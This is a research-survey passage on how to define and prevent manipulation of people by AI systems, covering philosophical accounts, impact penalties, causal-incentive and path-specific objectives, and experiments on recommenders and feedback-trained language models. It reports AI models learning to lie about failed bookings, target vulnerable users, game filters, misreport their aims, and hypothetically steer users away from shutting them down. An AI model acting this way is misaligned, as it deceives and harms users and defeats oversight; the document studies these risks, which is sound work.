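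A test of motive defines manipulation better than a list of techniques does, because it also applies to gentle persuasion. But it relies on the AI to report its aims truthfully, and an impact penalty gives the AI no reason to do that. If a truthful report would lead people to interrupt a high-reward plan, the AI has a reason to misreport its aims.

### When explaining becomes manipulating

Armstrong once thought that manipulation might have a simple definition, because designers could forbid an AI to aim at certain outcomes. In another post, he explained that he had come to doubt this because almost any AI has a reason to influence people, since what they do affects whether it achieves its goals. Even a friendly AI would aim for people to be happy instead of miserable, so their states of mind would be part of its goal.

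Forbidding manipulation would require a way to tell it apart from explanation. Someone who explains a complicated subject well will simplify it, leave out arguably relevant details and emphasise whatever helps the listener most. A clever manipulator does all of these things too. Truthfulness doesn't separate the two, because people can mislead others using only true statements, or even the whole truth in a carefully chosen order.

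The only difference Armstrong could find between explanation and manipulation was that explanation leaves people with a better understanding. But understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for increasing it means rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind, which is close to what the designers wanted to prohibit.

A commenter showed with an abstract example that a better understanding may not be enough either. The same problem can arise when a town chooses between two suppliers of pumps. The residents expect the first supplier's pumps to last 10 years and the second's to last 20. The true figures are 5 and 7, so they would still choose the right supplier. An AI then shows them extensive, accurate records for the second supplier only. They correctly lower their estimate for its pumps to 7 years but still expect 10 from the first supplier's, so they switch to the worse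 pumps even though their beliefs are now more accurate. The commenter would call this manipulation if the AI did it on purpose.

Other commenters defended the distinction. They argued that if aiming for a state of mind is manipulation, then a teacher who wants pupils to understand something is manipulating them, and that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so people rely partly on their values even when judging teaching.

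The same defender suggested defining what an AI may do instead of what it may not. Computer security specialists often prefer a list of permitted programs to a list of blocked ones, because anything they forget is then blocked by default. An AI could estimate how useful each fact would be to a listener, given what the listener already believes and wants, and offer the most useful facts without aiming for any conclusion. Armstrong agreed that explanation could probably be defined, but he wasn't confident that explanation without manipulation could be.

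The suggestion is an improvement because it rules out lies and gives the AI no conclusion to push, but it would not have protected the town. Given what the residents believed, more information about either supplier could only help them, so the one-sided records would have counted as useful. To exclude those records, the AI would have to judge usefulness by what it knows and the residents don't, and it would then be deciding for them which choice is better.

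Byrnes objected to the other half of the suggestion, that the AI should have no stake in what people conclude. He most wants AI to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people, but he doubted that it could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. It would have to notice confusion and plan how to clear it up, and because beliefs and desires are entangled, doing so would also affect what the listener wants.

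The commenter with the two-supplier problem nevertheless thought that Armstrong had claimed too much. Armstrong had shown that simple definitions of manipulation fail, but showing that no definition exists is much harder. Philosophers and AI researchers have tried many definitions.

### Seven accounts and a case that each gets wrong

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), sorts most philosophical accounts into three rough groups, which describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four features that a definition for AI systems might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. For each account, the table gives a case that it gets wrong when used alone, with most cases taken from these two works.

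| Account | Influence is manipulative if | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | It works without the target's deliberation | Misses a guilt trip, which the target may think about at length |
| Trickery | It gives the target a false belief, an unfitting emotion or some other faulty state of mind | Misses emotional blackmail in which every threat to sulk is sincere |
| Pressure | It makes refusal costly, but not so costly as to be coercion | Misses Iago's lies to Othello |
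| Incentive | The AI's training rewards it for changing people | Includes a maths tutor rewarded for correcting pupils' mistakes |
| Intent | It is part of the AI's plan for reaching an objective | Misses a chatbot that copies a manipulative line from its training text without planning anything |
| Covertness | The target doesn't know how the influence works | Misses a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone |
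| Harm | It leaves the target worse off | Misses a trick that stops somebody from going back to an abusive partner |

Supporters of each account have tried to repair it. Very few influences bypass deliberation completely, so a looser version counts any influence that doesn't work through reasons as manipulation. But that includes graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, and even dressing well for a job interview. The definition could treat fitting emotions as a kind of reason, so that the pictures would no longer count. But someone would then have to decide which emotional appeals are fitting, and Noggle points out that this is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

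Trickery accounts of manipulation need a standard for faulty states of mind, and philosophers disagree about whose standard to use. If the standard is the influencer's, an AI that has come to believe its frightening story about the pump isn't manipulating anyone by repeating it. This would be a poor rule for an agent that may be able to alter its own beliefs. If the standard is objective, an AI that honestly passes on a mistaken water test result is manipulating people. Someone also has to know the truth to apply this standard, and designers often won't when the AI knows more than they do.

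Covertness is the most influential account of manipulation in discussions of technology. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. The nagging teenager doesn't fit this division well, because the parent knows what is happening and is still free to refuse. Another difficulty is that few people understand how a recommendation system works, so almost everything it shows them could count as covert. Carroll and colleagues could not say in general which facts about a system its users have to know.

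A rule against hidden influence misses nagging, but that may not matter much to a designer, who can add a separate rule limiting how often an AI repeats a request. It matters more that the rule against hidden influence might penalize all advice from a system too complicated to explain, even if the advice is good.

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would cover a system that did something manipulative once, by accident, while trying out random actions. But if the definition includes intent, designers have to discover what the AI was planning. By one technical definition, an agent intends an action if it could have done something else and expected nothing else to serve its goals better. Applying this requires knowing the agent's goals and beliefs about the world, which are usually implicit in a language model. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a weaker condition, that the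 manipulator doesn't care whether its influence shows people good reasons to do what it wants. This would probably cover the chatbot in the table, but designers would still have to find out what the system takes into account.

Defining harm raises the baseline problem again, because designers can only say that an AI has made someone worse off by comparing that person with how they would otherwise have been. If the baseline is how people were before, a news app harms its readers whenever it informs them, since any change counts as harm. Designers could instead compare readers with how they would have been without the app, but they would then have to decide whether the alternative is random articles, articles in date order, a competitor's app or no app at all. Readers might also have become more extreme without the app, and this baseline would treat that change as harmless. Carroll and colleagues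 conclude that such choices depend on an unstated judgement about which changes in people are good.

Some researchers have avoided the judgement by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a maths tutor would be useless if it didn't try to change what its pupils believed, and that people can knowingly ask for such influence.

### Combining the accounts

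On the simplest combined account, manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This covers most ordinary examples but doesn't explain why such different things share a name. Noggle has proposed that both work by causing a mistake. Trickery puts something faulty into a person's mind, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. He says it is an open question whether other philosophers will accept this account of pressure.

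Designers could also define manipulation as wrongful influence. This would classify every case correctly by definition, but it wouldn't help an AI decide which influences are wrongful. Most philosophers avoid such definitions for a similar reason, preferring to identify the facts that make an act wrong.

A more radical view is that manipulation has no exact definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that it has many typical features, such as deceit, pressure and shrewdness, but that none is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen developed the idea in 2025, arguing that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

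A penalty on manipulation can grow with the number of typical features present, so it doesn't need a sharp boundary. But an AI that minimises this penalty will look for ways to change minds as much as possible while showing as few of those features as possible. The gentle conversation Armstrong imagined, for example, would incur a very small penalty.

Work published in 2026 still uses several of these accounts, most commonly hidden influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts it with open appeals to people's judgement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) combine two accounts, bypassing reason and trickery. They also separate the harm of the process, which they consider present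 in all manipulation, from the harm of the outcome, which depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change is bad for the person.

Other researchers use lists of strategies or clusters of features. *CogManip* (2026), a test for language models, gives rules for spotting 15 strategies. Under one rule, a model is fabricating if its private reasoning contains no solid evidence but its answer presents specific figures. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) starts from hidden influence and adds features such as exploiting weaknesses and tailoring messages to a person, but it doesn't require all of them.

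Researchers still do not agree on how to define manipulation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* finds that current frameworks cannot yet reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

### Whether impact can be measured without values

Impact measures that don't mention people's minds at all run into similar trouble. Shah argued in 2018 that any concept of impact must have at least one of three faults: it depends on human values, it fails to prevent some catastrophe, or it stops the AI from doing anything useful. He imagined a world where people cared enormously about being better than machines at games. In that world, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, would have been a catastrophe, although its physical effects were tiny. A measure would need information about what people value to prohibit AlphaGo in that world and permit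 it in this one.

Turner replied that an AI could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, if only by switching it off. He thought that catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals and harmless events do not, so one could tell them apart by measuring lost ability, without knowing the goals. He argued that people's goals are not the kind where a single defeat ruins everything forever. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, and said he had yet to see one.

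A critic suggested that people might want never to cause extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner conceded that impact measures do nothing to prevent suffering inside an AI's own computations, but he considered this a separate problem that his claim was not meant to cover. He also doubted that the goal was so absolute. Still, simulated suffering seems like the kind of example he had asked for, since it could be terrible without changing anything outside the computer.

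Armstrong argued more generally that for any useful thing an AI might do, somebody can invent a set of preferences by which it is the worst thing possible. An AI that had to have a low impact by every set of preferences could therefore do nothing. Turner objected that the same reasoning would show that no AI could ever be friendly. He thought a measure only needs to keep the impact low for most reasonable goals. Armstrong answered that in his experience he always needed some human values to say which goals were reasonable. Turner expected an extremely broad set of goals to be enough, including goals as arbitrary as seeing many blue pixels, for the same reason he expected random auxiliary rewards to work.

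Armstrong illustrated the dispute with a robot crossing a shallow pool that has a bucket of water at its edge. The robot can save time by kicking the bucket into the pool. If people care only about the amount of water, anyone can refill the bucket. If a factory needs the exact balance of salts in the water, replacing it takes a lot of work. If the water comes from the last bath that somebody's late husband took, nothing can replace it. Always walking around the bucket isn't a general solution, because almost every action is irreversible in some way, and sometimes kicking the bucket is worth it.

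Defenders of value-free measures could explain part of this. One argued that attainable utility would reflect the cost of replacing the water, so the robot would be more careful with an expensive mixture. Another proposed counting a change as significant only if it predictably affected a large amount of energy. The robot would then protect the bucket if a slight change in the salts would later cause a nuclear reactor to explode. Both ideas work for industrial water but not for the bathwater, which is valuable only because of what it means to one person. Krakovna pointed out that a measure with no information about human preferences could give the same penalty for kicking either bucket.

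Changes in people's minds are more like the bathwater example than the example of the factory's salts. The real test results and the invented story about the pump lead to the same vote and the same new pump, and differ mainly in how the residents were treated. Turner's answer is therefore fairly persuasive about an AI that seizes power, but much less persuasive about the narrow deceptions that his penalty fails to discourage.

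On AXRP, Krakovna agreed with Shah that a useful impact measure that doesn't depend on values is probably impossible. She didn't think this mattered much, because designers can put human preferences into the way a measure describes the world, or into the weights it gives to different options. Armstrong similarly argued that low impact needs some human values but not all of them, because people with very different values can still agree about what counts as a small effect. The same may be true of manipulation. Residents who disagree about whether a frightening photograph is fair could all agree that forged test results are unfair.

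### What partial rules can achieve

Ackerman and Cohen make a reasonable case that manipulation has no exact definition, although nobody has proved it. The case against a value-free definition is stronger, because values enter through choices that look technical in both the bucket case and the harm account. Partial rules can still be useful even if both conclusions are right, since a rule that depends on values and has vague edges can prevent a good deal of manipulation.

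*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that labelling manipulative tactics helps people resist them. In the study, 488 people asked a language model for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority in the model's replies and explained what hidden incentives they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of participants without the labels.

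This is a large effect from a list that isn't meant to be complete. But every participant talked to a manipulative model, so the experiment can't show whether the labels would also make people distrust honest advice. And it didn't test a model trained to persuade people without triggering the labels, which is what an impact penalty based on them would encourage.

Akbulut and colleagues give a reason for caution about such a penalty. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a language model that had a covert goal. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards, which also favoured one side. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative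 techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

That result fits Armstrong's warning that a list of techniques may not include whatever changes people's minds, but it does not test the warning directly. The researchers could not separate the effect of manipulation from that of fair persuasion, so they called their measure "persuasive efficacy".

Another partial rule would rely on people's own judgement of what counts as manipulation, but Byrnes was not reassured by this idea. He thinks people call an action manipulated when they trace it to someone else's free will instead of the person's own. But every desire has earlier causes, so the better an AI can predict people, the less basis it will have for this distinction. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't. An AI that learned from their judgements could gradually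 shift what they approve of while still classifying its own influence as counsel.

Several commenters thought he was too pessimistic. One described deception without mentioning free will: an agent says something false or incomplete, and another person forms a false belief because of it and then acts in a way that serves the agent's aims. Another pointed to clear cases in which people consent to having their minds changed, such as therapy and coaching. A third replied that many people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated by the coach or therapist. Consent given beforehand is a prediction about what a person will think afterwards, which can be wrong.

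Another proposal was to instruct the AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. Discussion of the proposal centered on an AI with a slight preference for a future full of pink ponies. The AI never lies, and it tells its user that it keeps describing such futures attractively. The proposal's defender thought the result would be acceptable if the user heard this and still came to want the ponies. The critic would want to switch the AI off now, but feared that the user in the example never would. The AI could choose, from the conversations the user wouldn't object to, the ones most likely to lead to a future full of ponies. It could even keep the user from asking the questions that would lead to its being shut down.

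The critic seems to be right if the AI is much better at predicting its user than the user is at noticing patterns, and if it cares enough about the ponies to search that hard. The defender assumed that the AI mainly wants to follow instructions, so a slight preference for ponies would rarely outweigh the instruction not to manipulate. They therefore disagree less about what manipulation means than about how much the AI has to gain from it.

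Armstrong also thought partial rules could help here. He recommended banning extreme techniques while bringing the AI's values closer to people's, because an AI with similar values has less reason to manipulate them. He also hoped to make AIs indifferent to some of the results of their influence. He wrote that, in theory, such methods could at best turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk, in which it still changes people's minds but not consistently in any direction it prefers.

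## Attempts to remove the incentive to change people, 2021 to 2026

Armstrong hoped to make an AI indifferent to some results of its influence, which suggests a way to prevent manipulation without defining it. If an AI gains nothing by changing what people believe or want, it has no reason to manipulate them. Its designers then have to find and remove the ways that changing people can raise its reward.

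### Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find these routes. The method uses a causal influence diagram, in which one node stands for the AI's decision, another for its reward, and the rest for other facts about the world. Arrows show which facts directly affect which others.

The main example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. Emotional users may be easier to predict, for instance, so the system could gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

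Everitt and colleagues say that the system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions if it can change its reward through those opinions. To test for one, they imagine a user who sees one set of posts but has the opinions that another set would have produced. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, this substitution can change the expected number of clicks. They proved that the incentive is possible only where a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the opinions, to the reward. The system has no such incentive over the user's original opinions, because it cannot alter them.

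Almost any post might affect a user's opinions, so the designers can't easily prevent the system from changing them. They can instead prevent those changes from affecting the reward. They use a separate model of the user's original opinions to predict how many clicks each post would get, and reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones.

Suppose the system shows a user ten posts a week for three weeks. At first, the user would click on six out of ten local news posts but only three out of ten angry ones. After a week of angry posts, the user would click on nine out of ten angry ones.

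| Posts shown | Real clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Local news for three weeks | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 18 |
| Angry posts for three weeks | 3 + 9 + 9 = 21 | 9 |

A system rewarded for real clicks makes the user angry, while one rewarded for predicted clicks shows local news. The predictions must describe the user as they were before the system influenced them. If the model learns from people who have already spent weeks with the system, its predictions will include that influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

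The diagrams show where an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is, and designers can draw them only if they know the causal relationships. The repaired recommender also shares a fault with the starting-state baseline. If the user takes up gardening, the system will keep choosing posts for somebody who doesn't garden. The designers could update the model from recent clicks, but the system has influenced those clicks, so the update would reopen the path that the repair closed.

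### Leaving one path out of the objective

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended the idea to an AI that acts over many steps. They call a part of the world delicate if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs may be delicate, because designers may have no ethical way to rank them, or may not trust themselves to write a ranking down.

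Their objective leaves out any benefit that reaches the AI through the delicate part. The calculation has four steps:

1. The designers divide the world into a delicate part, such as people's opinions, and everything else.
2. They choose a default action and forecast how the delicate part would develop if the AI took it.
3. For each action the AI is considering, they forecast everything else while keeping the delicate part as it was in the default forecast.
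4. The AI chooses the action that earns the most reward in this mixed forecast.

If a is the action under consideration and ā is the default action, then, apart from a constant,

value of a = expected reward if the AI does a but people's opinions develop as they would after ā

The mixed forecast describes a world that will probably never exist, in which the AI has acted but nobody's opinions have changed in response. Taylor proposed a simpler version in 2016, mostly for single decisions.

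Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the forecast still places the person on the path after a push. The short way looks blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long way.

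The agent does not try to keep the person in place. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, and Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. They also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time, so it occasionally pushed the person by accident and then used the clear path. It earned 1.43 points on average. On a hidden score that deducted 11 points for a push, it got 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

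However, an agent with this objective also has no reason to pull the person out. Similarly, if an AI misleads people by mistake, the next default forecast starts from their false belief. The AI then has no reason to correct the belief and can benefit from it.

### What the objective does to the pump example

Suppose that in the first task the AI earns 1 point for each complaint below the expected 60. Repairing the pump removes 40 complaints but loses the AI 5 points, while persuading residents that the noise is healthy removes 50 and loses it none. The second task is the earlier vote on replacing the contaminating pump, and winning it earns 100 points. The AI can win by presenting real test results, which loses it 5 points, or by inventing a story, which loses it none. The designers mark residents' opinions as delicate in both tasks.

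| Task | Plan | Ordinary reward | Reward with opinions protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce complaints | Repair the pump | 35 | 35 |
| Reduce complaints | Persuade residents that the noise is healthy | 50 | 0 |
| Win the vote | Show real test results | 95 | −5 |
| Win the vote | Invent a story | 100 | 0 |
| Win the vote | Say nothing | 0 | 0 |

The objective solves the first task, provided the designers protect residents' tolerance of noise but not their knowledge of how loud the pump is. If they protect that knowledge too, the forecast will show residents complaining about a silent pump, and the repair will score −5.

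In the second task, the AI can succeed only by changing minds, so it has no reason to produce the test results. It is also indifferent between inventing the story and saying nothing. The objective removes the reward for lying but doesn't penalise it, so any small advantage elsewhere could lead the AI to lie. For example, it would tell the story if doing so saved it a little work on another task.

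The path-specific objective still compares well with a penalty on how far opinions move from a baseline. Such a penalty creates a stasis incentive, because the AI can lower it by keeping people's opinions close to the forecast baseline. The path-specific objective ignores people's actual opinions, so the AI gains nothing by changing them or by preventing them from changing.

### The default action is another baseline

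The designers still need to forecast people's opinions under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to forecast what would happen under a trusted policy. If the designers can't simulate this, they can use a rule for how opinions usually change, or assume that opinions stay as they are. Farquhar and colleagues treat the model of original opinions as an example of the last method, which works only if people change little.

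If the trusted policy is to do nothing and the forecast starts from the present, the forecast is close to the stepwise inaction baseline. However, a wrong forecast of people's opinions gives an AI with an impact penalty a reason to push people towards the forecast opinions, while an AI with a path-specific objective plans as if people already held them.

Nobody can check the mixed forecast by experiment if it covers more than one step. Once a town receives the AI's message, nobody can observe what would have happened if the message had affected everything except the residents' minds. Designers can calculate this in a simulation, but outside one they need further assumptions to estimate it.

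### Influence that remains without an incentive

An AI with no incentive to influence people may still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulation in which neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more likely to return. Every ten steps the best networks replaced the worst, which favoured networks that made their users predictable. The researchers scored the networks as if users' preferences had followed the default. They left users' loyalty unprotected because they considered it fair to win loyalty with good service.

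Over 100 runs, all three kinds of default slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still changed considerably, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

The method therefore makes an AI safe only if people's opinions are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable opinion to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influence from many directions, but they cannot prove it. In their most worrying example, the posts that most interest a user would also radicalise that user, so a recommender can radicalise people just by showing them what interests them.

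Designers also have to decide which states to protect. This is a smaller judgement than defining manipulation, but the paper calls it a complicated ethical decision. If designers protect political opinions but forget loneliness, a recommender can still gain by making its users lonely, as long as lonely people click more.

Protected beliefs are also hard to observe. In their persuasion experiments, Akbulut and colleagues counted strengthened beliefs only among participants who began neutral or in agreement with the model's goal, and reversed beliefs only among those who began opposed. Comparing these results with the control group's gives an average effect, but it can't show what any one participant would have believed without the model.

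### Penalising distance from natural preferences

Designers could instead leave the incentive in place and penalize the AI for acting on it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) did this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which is probably the closest study to a direct test of an impact penalty on changes in people. They called the changes they trusted "safe shifts" and noted that choosing them corresponds to choosing a baseline in research on side effects.

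The simplest baseline was the user's initial preferences. Since people also change without a recommender's help, a second baseline used the preferences they would develop if a recommender showed them items at random. The deviation is

the sum, over time, of the expected value of (enjoyment of the chosen item under actual preferences − enjoyment of the same item under baseline preferences)

The measure is large if people enjoy what they choose only because the recommender has changed them. To apply it before releasing a recommender, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of earlier users to predict how the recommender would change people's preferences. In their simulation, the network did almost as well as a method that was given the exact way preferences changed.

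A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. One that looked only at the next choice did so less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way. On the study's measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still kept users engaged.

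This shows that a baseline penalty can restrain a recommender, but it is weak evidence that the penalty is hard to game, because the researchers judged the recommender by the same kind of distance it had learned to keep small. The formula can also miss changes in a user's interests. Suppose a user would naturally give both gardening and politics an interest score of 5. If the recommender shows only gardening, and the user's interest in politics falls to 0 while the interest in gardening stays at 5, the deviation is zero. And because the formula adds positive and negative differences, a rise of 3 one week can cancel a fall of 3 the next. Carroll and colleagues said that other distances could easily replace theirs. They also warned that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will discourage some harmless recommenders.

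*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines the choice more generally, using a model in which an action can change both the state of the world and the reward function that represents what a person wants. The paper compares eight natural ideas of what an aligned AI should aim for. Each may fail to prevent undesirable influence or else is too cautious to be practical, and the paper concludes that this trade-off seems inherent in choosing any objective.

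### Harms's distance between values

In 2024 Harms made a baseline distance part of a formula for corrigibility, here meaning an AI's openness to human correction:

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity between people's values with the AI and their values if it does nothing

Empowerment is how much the AI increases people's power. Harms measured a person's power by how much better things turn out, according to that person's values, if they act on those values instead of on randomly chosen ones. In his example, a queen whose servants bring the dinner she orders 70% of the time has a power over her diet of about 31 on his scale. If they always bring what she orders, it is about 57. If they ignore her orders and tell from her face which food she likes best, her power is zero, even though she always gets that food.

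An AI that maximised only empowerment might change people's values if that made them more powerful. Harms therefore multiplied empowerment by a similarity score, which is 1 if the two forecasts of people's values are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ more. One version is e⁻ᴰ, where D is the KL divergence between the forecasts. The score again depends on distance from an inaction baseline, but it covers what people value instead of Armstrong's millions of physical and economic quantities.

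Suppose a resident has a 50% chance of coming to care about preserving the town's old pump house. If an AI gave an accurate history lesson about how the pump house helped end a cholera outbreak, the chance would rise to 80%. The similarity score would fall from 1 to 0.82, so the AI will give the lesson only if it raises empowerment by more than 21%. A false story that changed the resident's values by the same amount would also score 0.82.

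An AI that protects someone from another manipulator scores even worse. Suppose a property developer is running a deceptive campaign that, without the AI, would reduce the chance to 10%. If the AI helps the resident see through the campaign, the chance stays at 50%. But the baseline is 10%, so the similarity score is only 0.6. The measure counts the AI's protection as a change in the resident's values, while it would count no change if the developer succeeded.

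Harms agreed that this was a serious fault. The AI would be reluctant even to give people general tools for defending themselves, and in the extreme case it might manipulate them on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so. He also noticed that if the AI did nothing, its owners would probably switch it off and build another, which might change their values over the following years. The first AI would then have a reason to change their values in the same way.

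He suggested fixing this by comparing only the present moment. He imagined an AI that used a quantum coin to decide each minute whether to freeze, with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that it would. The baseline would be the world in which it had just frozen for a minute. The AI could then protect people from outsiders when they asked, because their values would hardly differ from what they would be if it had frozen.

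This resembles the stepwise inaction baseline and would let gradual influence through. Suppose the AI raises the resident's chance of caring about the pump house from 50% to 80% in 300 steps of 0.1 percentage points, each measured against a new baseline. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the 300 divergences add up to about 0.0007, compared with 0.19 if a single lesson made the same change. Even if the designers multiplied all 300 similarity scores together, the product would be above 0.999.

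A year later Harms found a worse flaw in the formula for power. It rewards good results when people's orders don't match their values, and penalises good results when they do. A capable AI could therefore score highest by obeying the mismatched orders and making the world as terrible as possible whenever orders and values matched, as they usually would. Harms advised keeping the formula only as a warning, and said that none of the researchers who had read it seemed to have noticed the problem. He had never recommended training an AI with it, and had more confidence in carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour.

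Turner suggested comparing how people with different goals would fare. If a shopper asks an AI for advice and ends up with blue shoes whatever shoes they originally wanted, the AI is probably manipulating them. Under his proposal, switching the AI on should not make people worse off, whichever of a wide range of goals they have. An accurate water test could pass, because it helps both residents who care most about health and those who care most about cost. But the comparison holds each possible goal fixed while the AI acts, and Turner acknowledged that real people do not have such definite goals.

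### Byrnes's argument that people's goals are unfinished

In May 2026 Byrnes centred his argument in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* on the idea that people don't fully know what they want for the long-term future. They work it out as they go, and the result depends on their circumstances and on what other people tell them. There may therefore be no finished set of values for good advice to reveal or manipulation to distort.

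Byrnes doubted that an AI could learn what manipulation means from its own experience. An AI that wants paperclips will resist changes to its goal because they would lead to fewer paperclips. It isn't trying to discover what it wants, so its experience has little in common with that of a person who is trying to work that out.

He also feared a gradual shift in what people approve of, which the AI could cause without breaking any social norm. If its goal were to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, it could change the norms, perhaps unintentionally, until people accepted that outcome.

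Byrnes considered replacing the do-nothing baseline with the conclusions a person would reach after unlimited reflection in good conditions. He thought the idea worth considering, but asked whether such reflection would have a definite result, whether people would like the result, and whether a person would stay sane long enough to reach it. He also didn't know how to train an AI to pursue such an abstract goal.

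Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that his measure applied to what people ultimately value, not to their plans. If an AI tells somebody that a shop is closed, the person changes plans but still values the same things, so the AI isn't penalised. In the pump example, this distinction would let the AI warn residents about contaminated water, because they valued their health before the warning and still do. It helps less with the history lesson, since the resident may not know whether the pump house matters for its own sake or as a reminder of the people it saved. Harms was still worried about an AI that changed his values by telling him a series of facts.

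Another reply argued that some natural concept of non-manipulation must exist, because any general intelligence needs it internally. A capable mind divides a large problem among parts that each work on a smaller one. If each part could take over the others to further its own task, the mind would be too disorganised to solve anything difficult. The commenter admitted that this doesn't show what the concept is.

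Byrnes answered with the example of somebody who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out. They don't shrink it in a hot dryer, because at the back of their mind they still want to look nice. Byrnes thought the only lesson for AI was the familiar one that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind. The commenter objected that people often lose sight of their larger aims. Byrnes agreed, but said they usually notice afterwards and learn from it.

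The argument from a mind's parts is ingenious, but those parts serve a common goal that can settle their conflicts. An AI advising a person whose goals are unfinished has no comparable goal to appeal to. The more modest reply that people's own judgement can draw the line well enough seems stronger, at least for an AI whose influence they can still recognise and correct. Byrnes was concerned with future AI that works more like a human brain, and he declined to comment on language models.

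### What trained models learn from the people who score them

Experiments on language models show that the incentive to influence people exists, at least when people's reactions determine the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the latest version of the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. They used 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

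| Setting | Why the ratings could mislead | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Users liked support for harmful desires | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | Users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | Say that the booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who made the harmful choice enjoyed it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
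| Political questions | Users liked agreement | Agree strongly with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none of it outside the advice setting. The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy setting vulnerable, using descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

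In the booking setting, a causal diagram would show that the model's message affects the user's belief about the booking, which affects the rating. Rewarding the model for real bookings would remove the gain from lying about them. The therapy setting has no remedy this simple, because the conversation is meant to affect the user's state of mind.

Williams and colleagues tried two other remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to the training mix did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had a second language model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the false claims of success. But the model then learned a subtler way to get the same reward, which was to steer users away from booking, for example by asking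 whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is close to the gaming that Armstrong feared from a list of forbidden techniques.

Another result is relevant to Christiano's suggestion to ask an AI what it is trying to do. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They cautioned that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Even so, a truthful-sounding account of good intentions is poor evidence that a model has them.

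The study involved no real users, and the researchers called the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in the Gemma-2 models, but the largest had 27 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The conversations were also short, because training over as many as ten steps was unstable.

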